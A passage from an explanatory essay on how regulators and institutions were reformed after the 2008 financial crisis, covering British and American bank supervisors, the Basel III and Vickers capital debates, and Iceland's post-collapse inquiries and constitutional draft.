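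Replacements were also scarce. One person at the Financial Services Authority (FSA) covered investment banking at both RBS and Barclays until September 2007. The post then stayed vacant until the end of April 2008, while a colleague did the work on top of existing duties. The FSA was already trying to hire 280 additional people, so replacing its experienced supervisors at the same time would have been very difficult.

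Replacements from another regulator or a large bank would probably also have assumed that financial innovation had made banks safer. Regulators, central bankers and investors around the world shared that belief before the crisis, and non-executive members of the FSA's board told the review team that they had largely shared it too.

This defence is convincing for front-line supervisors in 2008 and 2009. It is weaker for the senior managers who had set the priorities. It also does not explain why so few outsiders held senior posts in 2013, after five years in which to find them.

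### Why Congress abolished one American regulator and strengthened another

Several US agencies shared the supervision of banks. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised savings banks, known as thrifts, and the companies that owned them. In 1989, after hundreds of thrifts had failed, Congress abolished the Federal Home Loan Bank Board and moved its supervisors into the newly created OTS.

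The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised IndyMac and Washington Mutual, two of the largest American banks to fail in 2008, as well as the parent company of the insurer AIG. Senate investigators reported in 2011 that OTS examiners had recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual over five years, but that their superiors had not forced the bank to correct them. The OTS had a financial reason to be lenient. It was funded by fees from the firms it supervised, and Washington Mutual supplied 12% to 15% of its revenue. Banks could also change regulators by changing their charter, as the mortgage lender Countrywide did when it moved to the OTS in 2007.

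One official's career shows the risk of keeping incumbents. Darrel Dochow held a senior post at the Bank Board in the 1980s, when it delayed action against Lincoln Savings, one of the costliest thrift failures of that decade. He was demoted but later rose to head the OTS's western region. In 2008 the Treasury's inspector general found that he had let IndyMac count $18 million of new capital in the previous quarter's accounts, which kept the bank in the highest capital category two months before it failed. His case is weak evidence about the hundreds of examiners who also stayed on.

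The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, also bore a large share of the blame. It had had the power to ban abusive mortgage practices by all lenders since 1994 but did not issue broad rules until July 2008. It also supervised the parent companies of Citigroup and Wachovia. In November 2009 Senator Christopher Dodd proposed moving most of its supervisory work to a single new agency.

The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). It gave the Federal Reserve supervision of the companies that owned thrifts and of any large non-bank firm that a new council of regulators judged a threat to the financial system. The Federal Reserve argued that it needed supervisory information to set interest rates and to lend to banks in a panic, which no other agency could do. Small banks also wanted to keep it as their supervisor, and in May 2010 the Senate voted 90 to 9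 to let them. The OTS supervised a shrinking industry and had few defenders. Congress seems to have considered which agency it could do without at least as much as which had performed worse.

Most OTS employees moved in July 2011 to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, and a smaller group went to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The act protected them from most dismissals and forced relocations for 30 months.

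### A new bureau with borrowed staff

The Federal Reserve lost its consumer-protection powers to a new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Elizabeth Warren, a law professor who had proposed such an agency in 2007, set it up, and Richard Cordray, a former attorney general of Ohio, became its first director. The bureau took examiners and lawyers from the Federal Reserve, the OTS and other regulators, and hired many others from outside. Staff who came from agencies that had treated consumer protection as a minor duty now worked for an agency dedicated to it. By its own count, the bureau had obtained about $21 billion for consumers by the end of 2024, which suggests that inherited staff can work differently under a new mandate and new leaders.

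The bureau's competence did not protect it politically. Opponents objected to its single director, whom the president could not freely dismiss, and to its funding, which came from the Federal Reserve instead of annual votes in Congress. The Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the president could dismiss the director at will, and upheld the funding in 2024. In 2025 the Trump administration ordered the bureau to stop most of its work and tried to dismiss the great majority of its roughly 1,700 staff, while Congress cut its funding cap by nearly half. The administration then argued that the bureau could no longer lawfully draw money from the Federal Reserve. A judge rejected this argument on 30 December 2025, and in January 2026 the acting director requested $145 million. At the start of 2026 the bureau was still open but much less active, and the dismissals were before an appeals court. The dispute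 was about the bureau's powers and independence, and had little to do with where its staff had come from.

### Two later failures

London Capital & Finance, a small British firm, collapsed in January 2019 after selling £237 million of high-risk bonds to about 11,600 people. Dame Elizabeth Gloster, a former appeal judge, investigated at the Treasury's direction and reported in December 2020 that the FCA had not supervised the firm effectively. The bonds were largely outside the FCA's remit, but the firm used its FCA authorisation to win investors' confidence. FCA staff focused too narrowly on the regulated part of the business, lacked training in spotting signs of fraud, and did not act on warnings from outside. Some contact-centre staff wrongly reassured callers about how well their investments were protected. Bailey had moved from the PRA to run the FCA in 2016, and Gloster held him and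 two other executives responsible for failings in their areas.

The FCA had inherited its staff and much of its culture from the FSA, so old habits may have contributed. But in 2014 the National Audit Office had described a more specific cause. The FCA had moved resources from supervising individual firms to reviewing whole markets, which left more small firms dealing with a contact centre instead of a named supervisor. Its supervisors complained that they lacked guidance on when to intervene at firms considered low-risk. The FCA then regulated more than nine firms for every employee. Newly hired supervisors could easily have missed the same warnings under the same arrangements.

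Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, a day after depositors withdrew more than $40 billion. Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led its own review of the failure. His team first blamed the bank's managers, but also found that supervisors had underestimated the bank's weaknesses as it grew and had been too slow to make it fix the ones they identified. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Barr's team traced part of the delay to a 2018 law and to the Federal Reserve's looser rules and less assertive supervision afterward. Staff described pressure to gather more evidence before acting and to reduce the burden on banks.

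Former OTS staff cannot have caused this failure, because the Federal Reserve had supervised the bank through its San Francisco branch. But as at Washington Mutual, examiners found problems that their agency did not force the bank to correct. Supervisors commonly seem reluctant to confront a profitable bank, and political demands for lighter regulation make them more reluctant, as they did at the FSA.

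Barr, like Turner, had arrived after most of the decisions he criticised. Michelle Bowman, who had been a Federal Reserve governor throughout the period, questioned how his team had prepared the review and called for an independent one. Barr had a reason to blame his predecessors and Bowman had a reason to dispute the review's account, so an outside inquiry would have been useful whichever of them was right.

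Silicon Valley Bank's British arm did less damage. Turner recommended in 2009 that the Financial Services Authority be more willing to make foreign banks hold capital in separate local companies. Under the PRA's later policy, Silicon Valley Bank turned its London branch into such a company in August 2022. When the American parent failed, the Bank of England sold the British company to HSBC for £1 over a weekend, and neither depositors nor taxpayers lost money.

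## Bank capital rules after 2008: insiders and an outside commission

After the 2008 crisis, governments also had to decide how large a loss a bank's shareholders should be able to bear. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central bankers and supervisors that sets international standards, rewrote its own rules. Britain, which was already planning to abolish the FSA, also asked the Independent Commission on Banking, which had no serving regulators as members, to consider how banks should be organised.

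### What capital does

A bank with 100 in assets, such as loans and bonds, might owe 97 to depositors and other lenders. The remaining 3 is equity, the shareholders' part of the bank's funding, which the bank never has to repay. If the bank loses 3 on its loans, the equity is gone, and any further loss falls on the lenders or on taxpayers who rescue them. A bank with equity of 10 could lose 10 before that happened. According to the Independent Commission on Banking's *Final Report* (2011), banks' assets had grown to about 40 times their equity before the crisis, twice the normal level, so a loss of 2.5% on those assets would have wiped out the equity.

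Most capital rules compare equity with risk-weighted assets instead of total assets. A loan with a risk weight of 50% counts as half its value, and a government bond may count as zero. If a bank has 100 in assets with an average risk weight of 40%, its risk-weighted assets are 40, and a 7% requirement means it needs only 2.8 in equity.

### The Committee replaces its own rules

The Committee's previous rules, Basel II, let large banks calculate many of these weights with their own models. In June 2007 the FSA gave Northern Rock permission to do so. The bank's required capital fell, and in July it announced a 30% increase in its interim dividend. Depositors began a run on the bank in September. The British commission concluded that risk weights had been falling while risk was rising. Basel II had also required banks to hold common equity, the kind of capital that absorbs losses most reliably,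 equal to only 2% of their risk-weighted assets.

The people who replaced these rules came from the same institutions as the people who wrote them. In 2009 the Committee grew from 13 countries to 27 jurisdictions, but the new members were also central banks and supervisors. Its chairman, Nout Wellink, ran the Dutch central bank, which a Dutch inquiry criticised in 2010 for licensing a bank that failed in 2009. The Committee drafted Basel III, and a body of central bank governors and heads of supervision approved it. The Committee's standards have no legal force, so Basel III could take effect only where national authorities adopted it.

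Basel III raised the minimum for common equity from 2% to 4.5% of risk-weighted assets. A further buffer of 2.5% brings the normal requirement to 7%, and a bank that uses the buffer faces limits on dividends and bonuses. The world's most important banks must hold between 1% and 3.5% more, and national authorities can add up to 2.5% when lending is growing too fast. The Committee also narrowed the definition of equity, so the real increase was larger than the change in percentages. It introduced a leverage ratio as a check on the risk weights, which requires capital of at least 3% of total exposures whatever their risk.

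### What the banks asked for

The Committee published its main proposals in December 2009 and invited comments. In June 2010 the Institute of International Finance, which represented the largest banks, warned that the planned reforms would leave output in the United States, the euro area and Japan about 3% lower by 2015 than it would be without them. An official group working with the Committee estimated that each additional percentage point of capital would lower output by roughly 0.2%.

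Banks wanted more time and softer definitions, and they got a good deal of both. The Committee had proposed that banks subtract certain doubtful assets from their equity in full, including deferred tax assets, which are future tax savings that may be worthless unless the bank makes a profit. In July 2010 it agreed to let some of them count, up to a limit. The leverage ratio became a requirement only in 2018, and the full buffers did not apply until 2019. In 2013 the Committee also relaxed a new rule on how much banks must hold in easily sold assets in case of a run.

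Banks did not prevent the large increase in required equity. By most accounts, Britain, Switzerland and the United States wanted higher requirements than Germany and France, whose banks would have found them harder to meet. The concessions alone don't meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because introducing the requirements slowly during a recession may also have been in the public interest.

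### The Committee marks its own work

The Basel Committee's *Evaluation of the impact and efficacy of the Basel III reforms* (2022) found that banks' average common equity rose from about 7% of risk-weighted assets in 2011 to about 13% in 2021. Most of the increase came from additional capital rather than from reducing assets. To separate the effect of the rules from the general trend, the Committee's staff compared banks that started with less equity to those that started with more. A bank that began one percentage point lower gained an extra 0.18 points over the next five years. This is consistent with the rules having had an effect, though the extra gain is small compared with the overall rise. They found no such catching up for the leverage ratio using the same method.

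The evaluation found no robust evidence that the reforms had reduced lending. Banks' costs of debt and equity fell, and fell more at banks that had started with less capital. These results count against the industry's 2010 forecasts. But the evaluation mostly covers the years up to 2019, when interest rates were low and no large crisis tested the banks. The Basel Committee also judged the reforms against its own original aims, so it asked whether banks had become safer, not whether much higher requirements would have been better.

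### The case for far more equity

Anat Admati, a finance professor at Stanford, and Martin Hellwig, an economist at the Max Planck Institute in Bonn, argued that the new requirements were still far too low. In *The Bankers' New Clothes* (2013), they called for equity of 20% to 30% of total assets, without risk weights. In November 2010, they and 18 other academics had signed a letter to the *Financial Times* proposing at least 15%.

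They mainly disputed the belief that equity is expensive. A bank with more equity is less risky for its shareholders, so they should accept a lower return. Suppose a bank's 100 in assets earn 5 a year and its lenders charge 4.5%. With equity of 4, the bank pays its lenders 4.32 and has 0.68 left for shareholders, a return of 17%. A 1% fall in the value of the assets would destroy a quarter of the shareholders' money. With equity of 20, the same fall would destroy only a twentieth. The bank could then pay shareholders 7%, and its total funding would still cost 5 a year. It would cost 7 only if shareholders still required 17%.

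Some of the cost to banks is real. Interest is tax-deductible and dividends are not, so at a tax rate of 25% the switch would cost this bank about 0.18 a year. Banks with little equity also borrow cheaply because lenders expect a government rescue. Admati and Hellwig replied that taxpayers fund both advantages, so losing them is a cost to the bank and not to society. The Committee later found that funding costs fell at weaker banks after capital increases, which fits their argument, although those increases were much smaller than the one they wanted.

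Regulators conceded some of this. In a 2010 study, the Basel Committee itself had found that net benefits were still rising at capital ratios somewhat above the one it chose. Turner, who had helped to negotiate Basel III as chairman of the FSA, said in a 2011 lecture that anyone designing a banking system from scratch should choose much higher ratios. He objected to a rapid transition, because banks might cut their lending instead of raising equity. Regulators also feared that lending would move to less regulated firms.

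Their other answer was that debt could absorb losses too, if regulators could cancel it or turn it into shares when a bank failed. Since January 2022 the largest international banks have needed equity and such debt together worth at least 18% of risk-weighted assets. This depends on the authorities' willingness to impose losses during a panic. Credit Suisse collapsed in March 2023, three months after the Committee published its evaluation. Its common equity had been 14.1% of risk-weighted assets at the end of 2022. The Swiss authorities cancelled about 16 billion francs of its riskiest debt but left its other bonds intact, and arranged a sale to UBS backed by public guarantees. Supporters of Basel III can answer that the bank lost the market's confidence and that more equity might not have prevented this. But its common equity was only 5.4% of total exposures, far below what Admati and Hellwig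 wanted, so we can't tell from its failure whether their proposal would have worked.

### The Vickers commission

The Chancellor set up the commission in June 2010 to consider "structural and related non-structural reforms" that would make British banking more stable and competitive. It had five members:

- John Vickers, the chairman, was an Oxford economist who had been chief economist of the Bank of England and head of the Office of Fair Trading, the competition authority.
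- Clare Spottiswoode had regulated the British gas industry.
- Martin Taylor had been chief executive of Barclays until 1998.
- Bill Winters had been joint head of JPMorgan's investment bank until 2009, and had helped to build its business in credit derivatives.
- Martin Wolf was the chief economics commentator of the *Financial Times*.

Two of the commission's five members were industry insiders. Neither had run a bank that the British government had to rescue, and neither worked for a bank during the inquiry. The commission could only make recommendations, so these two had no power to decide policy.

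The Independent Commission on Banking's main proposal was ring-fencing. Large banks would have to put deposits and overdrafts for individuals and small businesses into a separate subsidiary, with its own capital and a mostly independent board. Trading and most derivatives would stay outside, while lending to large ordinary companies could go on either side. If the trading business failed, the authorities could let its creditors take losses while people kept access to their accounts. The commission estimated that between a sixth and a third of British banks' £6 trillion in assets would end up inside the fence. It considered splitting banks up completely, but thought a strong fence would bring most of the benefit at a lower cost, and it saw legal obstacles to a full split.

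The commission wanted large retail banks to hold common equity of at least 10% of risk-weighted assets, compared with 7% under Basel III before any surcharge. Large banking groups would need equity and loss-absorbing debt totalling 17% to 20%. Insured depositors would be repaid before other unsecured creditors. The table applies the different equity standards to a bank with 100 in assets and an average risk weight of 40%.

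| Standard | Requirement | Capital per 100 of assets |
|---|---|---|
| Basel II | 2% of risk-weighted assets | 0.8 |
| Basel III with its standard buffer | 7% of risk-weighted assets | 2.8 |
| Basel III leverage ratio | 3% of total exposures | 3 |
| Vickers commission | 10% of risk-weighted assets | 4 |
| Admati and Hellwig | 20% to 30% of total assets | 20 to 30 |

On equity, the outside commission was much closer to the Basel Committee than to the Committee's academic critics. It departed further from Basel by recommending the ring-fence.

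### What Parliament enacted and later loosened

Parliament put ring-fencing into law in 2013, with support from the main parties. It also gave the regulator power to break up a bank that tried to get around the ring-fence. A parliamentary commission that included Justin Welby, soon to be Archbishop of Canterbury, had asked for this power. But the government softened other parts of the plan. It rejected the Vickers commission's proposal to raise the leverage ratio to about 4% for the largest retail banks, and it let ring-fenced banks sell simple derivatives to their customers. In 2016 Vickers complained publicly that the Bank of England was planning smaller extra buffers than his commission had recommended.

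The fence took full effect in January 2019 for banks with more than £25 billion of core deposits. HM Treasury's *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth* (2026) describes a 2022 review of the fence by an independent panel led by Keith Skeoch, a former chief executive of the investment company Standard Life Aberdeen. The panel found that the fence had made the large retail banks more resilient, but that rules written into legislation were too rigid. In February 2025 the government raised the threshold to £35 billion and exempted retail banks that do little trading.

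Two months later the heads of four of the five banking groups with ring-fenced banks asked the Chancellor to abolish the regime. Barclays did not join them, although its large investment bank might have made it seem the most likely to object to the fence. The government kept the fence but decided to loosen it further. Its proposals would let ring-fenced banks carry out activities that the rules otherwise forbid, within an allowance worth up to 10% of their risk-weighted assets for credit risk. HM Treasury thinks this could release up to £80 billion of finance for businesses and infrastructure. HM Treasury's *Ring Fencing Consultation* (2026) invited comments on the detail until 8 September. Other changes depend on a bill before Parliament and on new PRA rules.

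The government refused an important request by some banks to move money from the retail side to the investment side without holding capital against the risk. Retail deposits were attractive because they were about 0.7 percentage points cheaper than market funding between 2010 and 2019. Other banks warned that the change could undermine depositors' confidence in the ring-fence, and ministers concluded that it would make the two sides too dependent on each other.

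### Basel III in 2026

The Basel Committee agreed on most of the remaining parts of Basel III in December 2017, including a limit on how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement. It finished revising the rules on trading in January 2019. *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall* reported that only about a third of member jurisdictions had fully adopted all the revised standards by September 2025. In March 2026, the Committee's oversight body said that about 75% had adopted the outstanding standards or would do so shortly (Bank for International Settlements [BIS], 2026).

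The largest financial centres have been slow, partly because each has waited for the others. The European Union applied most of the package in January 2025 but delayed the trading rules until 2027 (Finadium, *UK regulator consults on Basel 3.1 with FRTB delayed to 2028*). Britain will start in January 2027 and add its rules on banks' own models for trading risk in January 2028. The PRA's *PS1/26* (2026) attributes an earlier one-year delay to uncertainty about other countries' timing and concern for competitiveness and growth.

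American regulators first proposed their version in July 2023, when Barr was the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision. It would have raised capital requirements for large banks by about 16%, and the banks campaigned against it with television advertisements. In March 2026 the regulators issued a replacement, which Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) calls a second full attempt. Schroeder's *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year* (2026) reports that Bowman, who now holds Barr's old post, expects the Federal Reserve to vote on the final rules in December. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* calculates that this and other recent changes, if all took effect as proposed, would lower the Tier 1 capital (common equity plus some instruments that resemble it) that banks must hold by 5.6% to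 7.9%, depending on the type of bank. The Bank of England also planned to relax its capital rules in July 2026 while warning of growing economic risks, according to Norman's *Bank of England to relax capital rules despite risks warning* (2026).

### Members, mandate or the need for agreement

The need for international agreement explains the difference between the Vickers commission's equity proposal and the international standard better than the commission's outside membership does. The commission wrote that the best policy would be much higher equity everywhere, and that it stopped at 10% partly because business might move abroad if Britain acted alone. Turner, an insider, held nearly the same view. In October 2010 a Swiss expert commission that included executives of UBS and Credit Suisse also recommended common equity of 10% for those two banks, and total loss-absorbing capital of 19%.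 The public officials who set the international standard had to reach a consensus among countries, and they settled for less equity than either national commission recommended.

The Committee's members had different biases, which should have helped expose exaggeration, as Krishna and Morgan found for panels of advisers. But the Committee decides by consensus, so the countries with the weakest banks could keep capital requirements down no matter how good the information was.

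Ring-fencing came more from the commission's mandate. The Chancellor told the commission to study the structure of banks, whereas the Committee worked on capital, liquidity and supervision. In 2012 a European Union group with a structural mandate also recommended moving large trading businesses into separate subsidiaries. Its chairman, Erkki Liikanen, was the governor of Finland's central bank, and one of its members had been Deutsche Bank's chief risk officer. In 2014 the European Commission proposed a law based partly on the group's work, but abandoned it in 2017 after governments and the European Parliament failed to agree.

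Membership may still have mattered in ways these comparisons cannot show. The commission had no earlier rules to defend and could say plainly that the risk weights had failed. The Committee added a leverage ratio as a backstop but kept the weights at the centre of its system. Outsiders may also have made ring-fencing easier for the public and Parliament to accept, but the only evidence is the support of the main parties, which had their own reasons to be tough on banks.

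The commission's independence later became a disadvantage. It finished its work in 2011 and had no part in administering the ring-fence, which was the PRA's job. When the banks asked for changes, they negotiated with the Treasury and the Bank of England, and Vickers could only object from outside. The Basel Committee, by contrast, still exists and regularly publishes which of its members have failed to adopt its rules.

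## Iceland after 2008: new leaders, an outside inquiry and a citizens' draft constitution

In October 2008 Iceland's three large banks, Glitnir, Landsbanki and Kaupthing, failed within days of each other. Britain and the United States kept most of their bank supervisors after the crisis, but Iceland, a country of about 320,000 people, replaced the heads of its central bank and financial supervisor. It also appointed an inquiry whose members came from outside finance, and asked a council without members of parliament to draft a new constitution, which parliament never enacted.

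### Why everyone was suspect

At the turn of the century the three banks' assets were worth slightly more than Iceland's annual output. By the end of 2007 they were worth nine times as much, according to the Special Investigation Commission's *Causes of the Collapse of the Icelandic Banks* (2010). The banks' main owners were among their largest borrowers, and shares were often the only security for their loans. The country's short-term debts, most of which had financed the banks, were 15 times the Central Bank's foreign currency reserves. The Central Bank therefore could not rescue the banks once foreign lenders withdrew.

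The Financial Supervisory Authority (FME) was too small to restrain the banks. Kaarlo Jännäri, a retired head of Finland's financial supervisor, reviewed it at the government's invitation under Iceland's loan agreement with the International Monetary Fund. In *Report on Banking Regulation and Supervision in Iceland* (2009), he found that the FME had about 45 staff two years before he wrote. More than a quarter had left in 2006, and many of the best had gone to better-paid jobs in finance. The firms it supervised paid for it through fees, had a formal say on its budget, and lobbied successfully to hold the budget down. Such lobbying is the kind of deliberate industry action that Carpenter and Moss look for before they speak of capture. But Jännäri also blamed timid supervisors, a narrow legal tradition and national pride in the banks, which he thought would have made tougher supervision futile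 during the boom.

Politicians had helped to create the problem. The government had planned to sell Landsbanki to many small owners, but in 2002 it sold 45% to a single investor group. The FME disliked the sale and approved it only after long deliberation. According to Jännäri, the precedent made it hard to refuse powerful owners at the other banks. Davíð Oddsson, the prime minister at the time of the sale, chaired the Central Bank's governors when the banks failed.

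### New leaders at the Central Bank

Protests brought down the government in January 2009. The new prime minister, Jóhanna Sigurðardóttir, asked the Central Bank's three governors to resign. One of them, Oddsson, refused, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Iceland's central bank chief refuses to leave* reported. On 26 February parliament replaced their posts with a single governor and a deputy. The old law had set no specific professional requirements. The Prime Minister's Office's *Central Bank Bill Becomes Law* (2009) explains that the governor and deputy now needed a degree in economics or a related subject and extensive experience, and that a three-person committee would assess candidates.

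The next day the government made Svein Harald Øygard, a Norwegian economist, interim governor. Øygard had been a senior finance ministry official during Norway's own banking crisis and had since worked for the consulting firm McKinsey, according to *Acting Governor and Deputy Governor of the Central Bank of Iceland appointed* (Prime Minister's Office, 2009). Moskwa (2009) reported in *Iceland picks little-known Norwegian to run c.bank* that analysts welcomed the choice of a technocrat.

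The foreign governor stayed for less than six months. His successor, Már Guðmundsson, came from the Bank for International Settlements in Basel. But he had earlier spent nearly two decades at Iceland's central bank, including ten years as chief economist (Central Bank of Iceland, *Már Guðmundsson takes over as Governor of the Central Bank*, 2009). The new deputy governor, Arnór Sighvatsson, had been the bank's chief economist since 2004, throughout the boom. The main lasting change was a five-member committee to set interest rates, with two seats for outside experts. The first outside members were Anne Sibert, a professor in London, and Gylfi Zoega of the University of Iceland (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister appoints Dr Anne Sibert and Dr Gylfi Zoega*, 2009).

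This arrangement brought in outsiders where trust was lowest but still relied on insiders whose knowledge was hardest to replace. It also let the bank keep working while the government looked for a permanent governor. Keeping the bank working might have been harder under an Icelandic interim governor with ties to one of the parties.

### Rebuilding the supervisor

The FME's board asked to step down on 25 January 2009, and its director left the same month. The deputy director ran the agency until April, then returned to his old job. The new chairman came from a university research institute. The new director, Gunnar Andersen, had recently run fraud control at the social insurance agency, but he had worked at Landsbanki from 1991 to 2003 and headed its international banking, according to the Central Bank of Iceland's *Gunnar T. Andersen recruited as the new Director General* (2009). The board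 gave him notice in early 2012, amid a dispute over his part in Landsbanki's offshore companies about a decade earlier, and the FME promoted its chief legal counsel to replace him.

The FME kept its existing staff and added to them. Its *Annual Report 2009* (2010) gives 73 employees in mid-2009, up from 66 a year earlier. The agency set up a forensic accounting unit, created a post for a senior legal adviser, and planned more inspections inside banks. Jännäri found that recruitment was no longer a problem. Iceland's banks had just collapsed and could not outbid the FME for staff, whereas British regulators lost supervisors to the banks after their reorganisation.

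Early in its recovery, the FME required the three new banks, which had taken over the old banks' domestic business, to hold capital of at least 16% of their risk-weighted assets, twice the usual international minimum. It hired the consultancy Oliver Wyman to help assess their business plans. This stricter approach suggests that the agency had become more willing to act, although the new, state-supported banks were in a weak position to resist.

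Jännäri had no vote on these decisions. He recommended broader powers for the FME, more inspections, a national register of large loans, and a merger with the Central Bank. As a foreigner he could criticise the sale of Landsbanki without offending a patron, but he relied on Icelandic officials for much of his information. He also misjudged the country's politics, thinking Iceland would probably join the European Union and adopt the euro within about five years. The merger took longer than the leadership changes, and the FME became part of the Central Bank of Iceland in 2020.

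### The Special Investigation Commission

Parliament set up its inquiry on 12 December 2008, while protesters beat drums and lit fires outside. Johnsen (2014), in *Investigation*, writes that members granted it exceptional powers to appease the crowd and answer the public's questions. The Special Investigation Commission (2010) had three members:

- Páll Hreinsson, the chairman, was a Supreme Court judge.
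- Tryggvi Gunnarsson was the parliamentary ombudsman, who investigates complaints against public bodies.
- Sigríður Benediktsdóttir was an economist at Yale University.

None of the Special Investigation Commission's members came from the banks or their regulators. The government had refused to appoint an international inquiry, which worried some economists. One of these economists conceded in VoxEU's *Iceland's special investigation* that the Commission had confirmed and documented in detail what many people already believed.

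The Commission could see records covered by bank secrecy, so it did not have to rely on what bankers chose to tell it. Its staff read the minutes of the banks' credit committees and traced the debts of 46 groups of connected borrowers, who owed 3,165 billion krónur in October 2008. In their accounts for the first half of that year, which the auditors approved without reservations, the banks had set aside 12 billion for losses on these loans, or 0.4%. Within a few months of the collapse, the estimated loss was 1,926 billion, or 61%.

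In April 2010 the Special Investigation Commission found that seven people had been negligent: Geir Haarde, who was prime minister when the banks failed; his finance and business ministers; the FME's director; and the three Central Bank governors. Hreinsson called it gross negligence at the press conference, according to International Business Times' *Iceland probe accuses former PM, ex-central bank head*.

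The Commission found that the Central Bank and the FME had failed in different ways. In September 2008 Glitnir asked the Central Bank for a loan worth up to a quarter of its currency reserves. The governors, who had not examined Glitnir's loans, refused and advised the government to buy 75% of the bank instead. Two days after the government agreed, Oddsson was shocked to learn that Glitnir's owners owed the bank 170 billion krónur. He believed that the Central Bank had no right to demand Glitnir's records, but the Commission pointed to a clause in the law that gave it that right. The FME knew who the largest borrowers were but had withheld their names from the Central Bank, citing bank secrecy. The FME said the Central Bank had not asked for the names, although one of the governors sat on the FME's board.

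The FME failed to act on what it knew. In March 2007 it concluded that Landsbanki's lending to one of its main owners was far above the legal limit. The law required the FME to set a deadline for correcting the breach, but it only asked the bank for a report. Landsbanki replied late and did not change its position. By then the bank had exceeded the limit for about two years, and it was never penalized. More knowledgeable staff would have helped the Central Bank with Glitnir, but the FME's staff had found the breach and needed a director who would enforce the law.

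### Prosecutions

The Commission could establish fault but could not punish anyone. Parliament decided which ministers to charge, so politicians were again judging former colleagues. In September 2010 it voted 33 to 30 to send only Haarde before a special court for ministers. Several members who voted to charge him voted against charging his business minister, who belonged to the party that now led the government. In 2012 the court convicted Haarde on one count, failing to hold cabinet meetings on the danger, and imposed no penalty.

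A new Special Prosecutor pursued the bankers. *Criminal Proceedings in the Wake of the Icelandic Banking Crisis* (Gunnarsson and Stefánsson, 2020) counts 806 cases that the office handled between 2009 and 2015, of which 208 concerned the crisis directly. The charges were mainly insider dealing, manipulation of the banks' share prices, and breach of trust through reckless lending. In 2015 the Supreme Court confirmed a sentence of five and a half years for Kaupthing's former chief executive. It had earlier convicted the top official of the finance ministry, who sold his Landsbanki shares in September 2008 while serving in the officials' group preparing for a crisis.

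Removing the old bankers made these cases easier. Gunnarsson and Stefánsson point out that the state had created new banks under new managers, who had less reason to obstruct investigators. The FME also supplied many of the cases. *Investigations by the Financial Supervisory Authority (FME)* (Gunnarsdóttir and Guðmundsdóttir, 2013) reports that by early 2013 the agency had referred 103 cases to the police or the Special Prosecutor and closed 98 without further action. An agency with a discredited past could evidently still do useful investigative work under new leaders.

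Iceland's small size caused some problems even for the courts. In 2020 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that a former Landsbanki executive had not had a fair trial, because one of the Supreme Court judges had lost money on shares in the bank.

### A constitution drafted without members of parliament

The new government also promised to replace the constitution of 1944. In 2010 a meeting of 950 citizens, drawn at random from the national register, discussed what a new one should contain. That November voters elected 25 people to draft it, and the law barred members of parliament from standing. Turnout was below 37%, compared with the usual 80% to 90%. Bjarnason (2013), an Icelandic blogger, blamed a confusing ballot, a short campaign and the knowledge that politicians could rewrite the draft.

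In January 2011 the Supreme Court annulled the election because technical flaws could have let officials trace individual votes, though nobody had alleged fraud. Parliament then appointed the winners to a Constitutional Council. One declined, and the next candidate on the list took the seat. The council's members now owed their seats to the parliament that the process was meant to bypass. Thorarensen, an Icelandic legal scholar, writes that the annulment cast doubt on the council's legitimacy.

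The council worked in public for four months. The University of Iceland's *The Constitutional Council* describes how it published its minutes, broadcast weekly sessions and invited comments through its website and social media. Its members included five professors, three other academics and four lawyers, according to Oxford University's politics blog, so they were less ordinary than foreign admirers sometimes suggested. In July 2011 they approved the draft by 25 votes to none.

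On 20 October 2012 parliament held an advisory referendum. About two-thirds of voters wanted the draft to form the basis of a new constitution, and majorities also favoured public ownership of natural resources not privately owned and equal weight for votes from all parts of the country. Turnout was just under half, so less than a third of the electorate backed the draft, not the 67% that Truthout's *Putsch* reports. The question left parliament free to change the text.

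### Why parliament never enacted it

An amendment to Iceland's constitution needs the approval of two successive parliaments, with a general election in between. The old parliament therefore had to pass the draft before the April 2013 election, and the new one had to pass it again unchanged. Opponents prolonged the debate, and the old parliament ended without a final vote. At the election, the two governing parties lost more than half their share of the vote. The Independence Party, which had opposed the draft, returned to office with the Progressive Party.

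Critics of the draft blamed its quality. According to nordics.info's *Iceland's Constitutional Revision and the "New Constitution"*, academics worried that the council had borrowed from too many other constitutions for the draft to be legally coherent. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, warned in 2013 that the proposed system was complex and could lead to political deadlock. These were serious faults, but parliament had 21 months to correct them and could also have passed the simpler provisions separately.

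Supporters blamed party interest. The openDemocracy article *Democracy on ice* describes how the Progressives, who had earlier supported a new constitution, joined the opposition. The rural parties would have lost seats under equal votes, and owners of fishing vessels stood to lose cheap access to a public resource. *Chain of Legitimacy* accuses parliament of trying to undermine a bill that voters had accepted. Thorvaldur Gylfason, an economist who sat on the council, wrote both of these and the Truthout account, so the three are not independent. The motives he describes are plausible, and the Progressives' change of course fits them, but he does not show that donations from vessel owners changed any votes.

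A third explanation is that members of parliament could veto the draft under the existing constitution but had been excluded from writing it. They had made no compromises to reach the text, and their reputations depended little on it. If party representatives had sat on the council, they could have warned it early about clauses that parliament would refuse. Oddsson, by contrast, could refuse to resign from the Central Bank but could not block an ordinary law that abolished his post.

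Including politicians on the council might not have been enough to get its draft adopted. Parliamentary committees had repeatedly failed to agree on a full revision since 1944, and a later attempt that began with talks among party leaders ended in 2021 without a vote on the resulting bill. In Ireland, politicians held a third of the seats at the constitutional convention of 2012 and none at the citizens' assembly of 2016, yet each led to an amendment that voters approved. The Irish parliament had agreed both times to put a proposal to a binding referendum. Iceland's parliament kept the final decision on the draft, which probably mattered more than who sat on the council.

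In 2013 parliament created a temporary procedure, valid until 2017, for amending the constitution without an intervening election. An amendment needed the votes of two-thirds of parliament's members, then a majority in a referendum that made up at least 40% of the electorate. The 2012 result would have fallen short of that threshold, and parliament never used the procedure. The 1944 constitution, as amended, remains in force, and the council's draft is now mainly a campaign demand.

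### What happened to public trust

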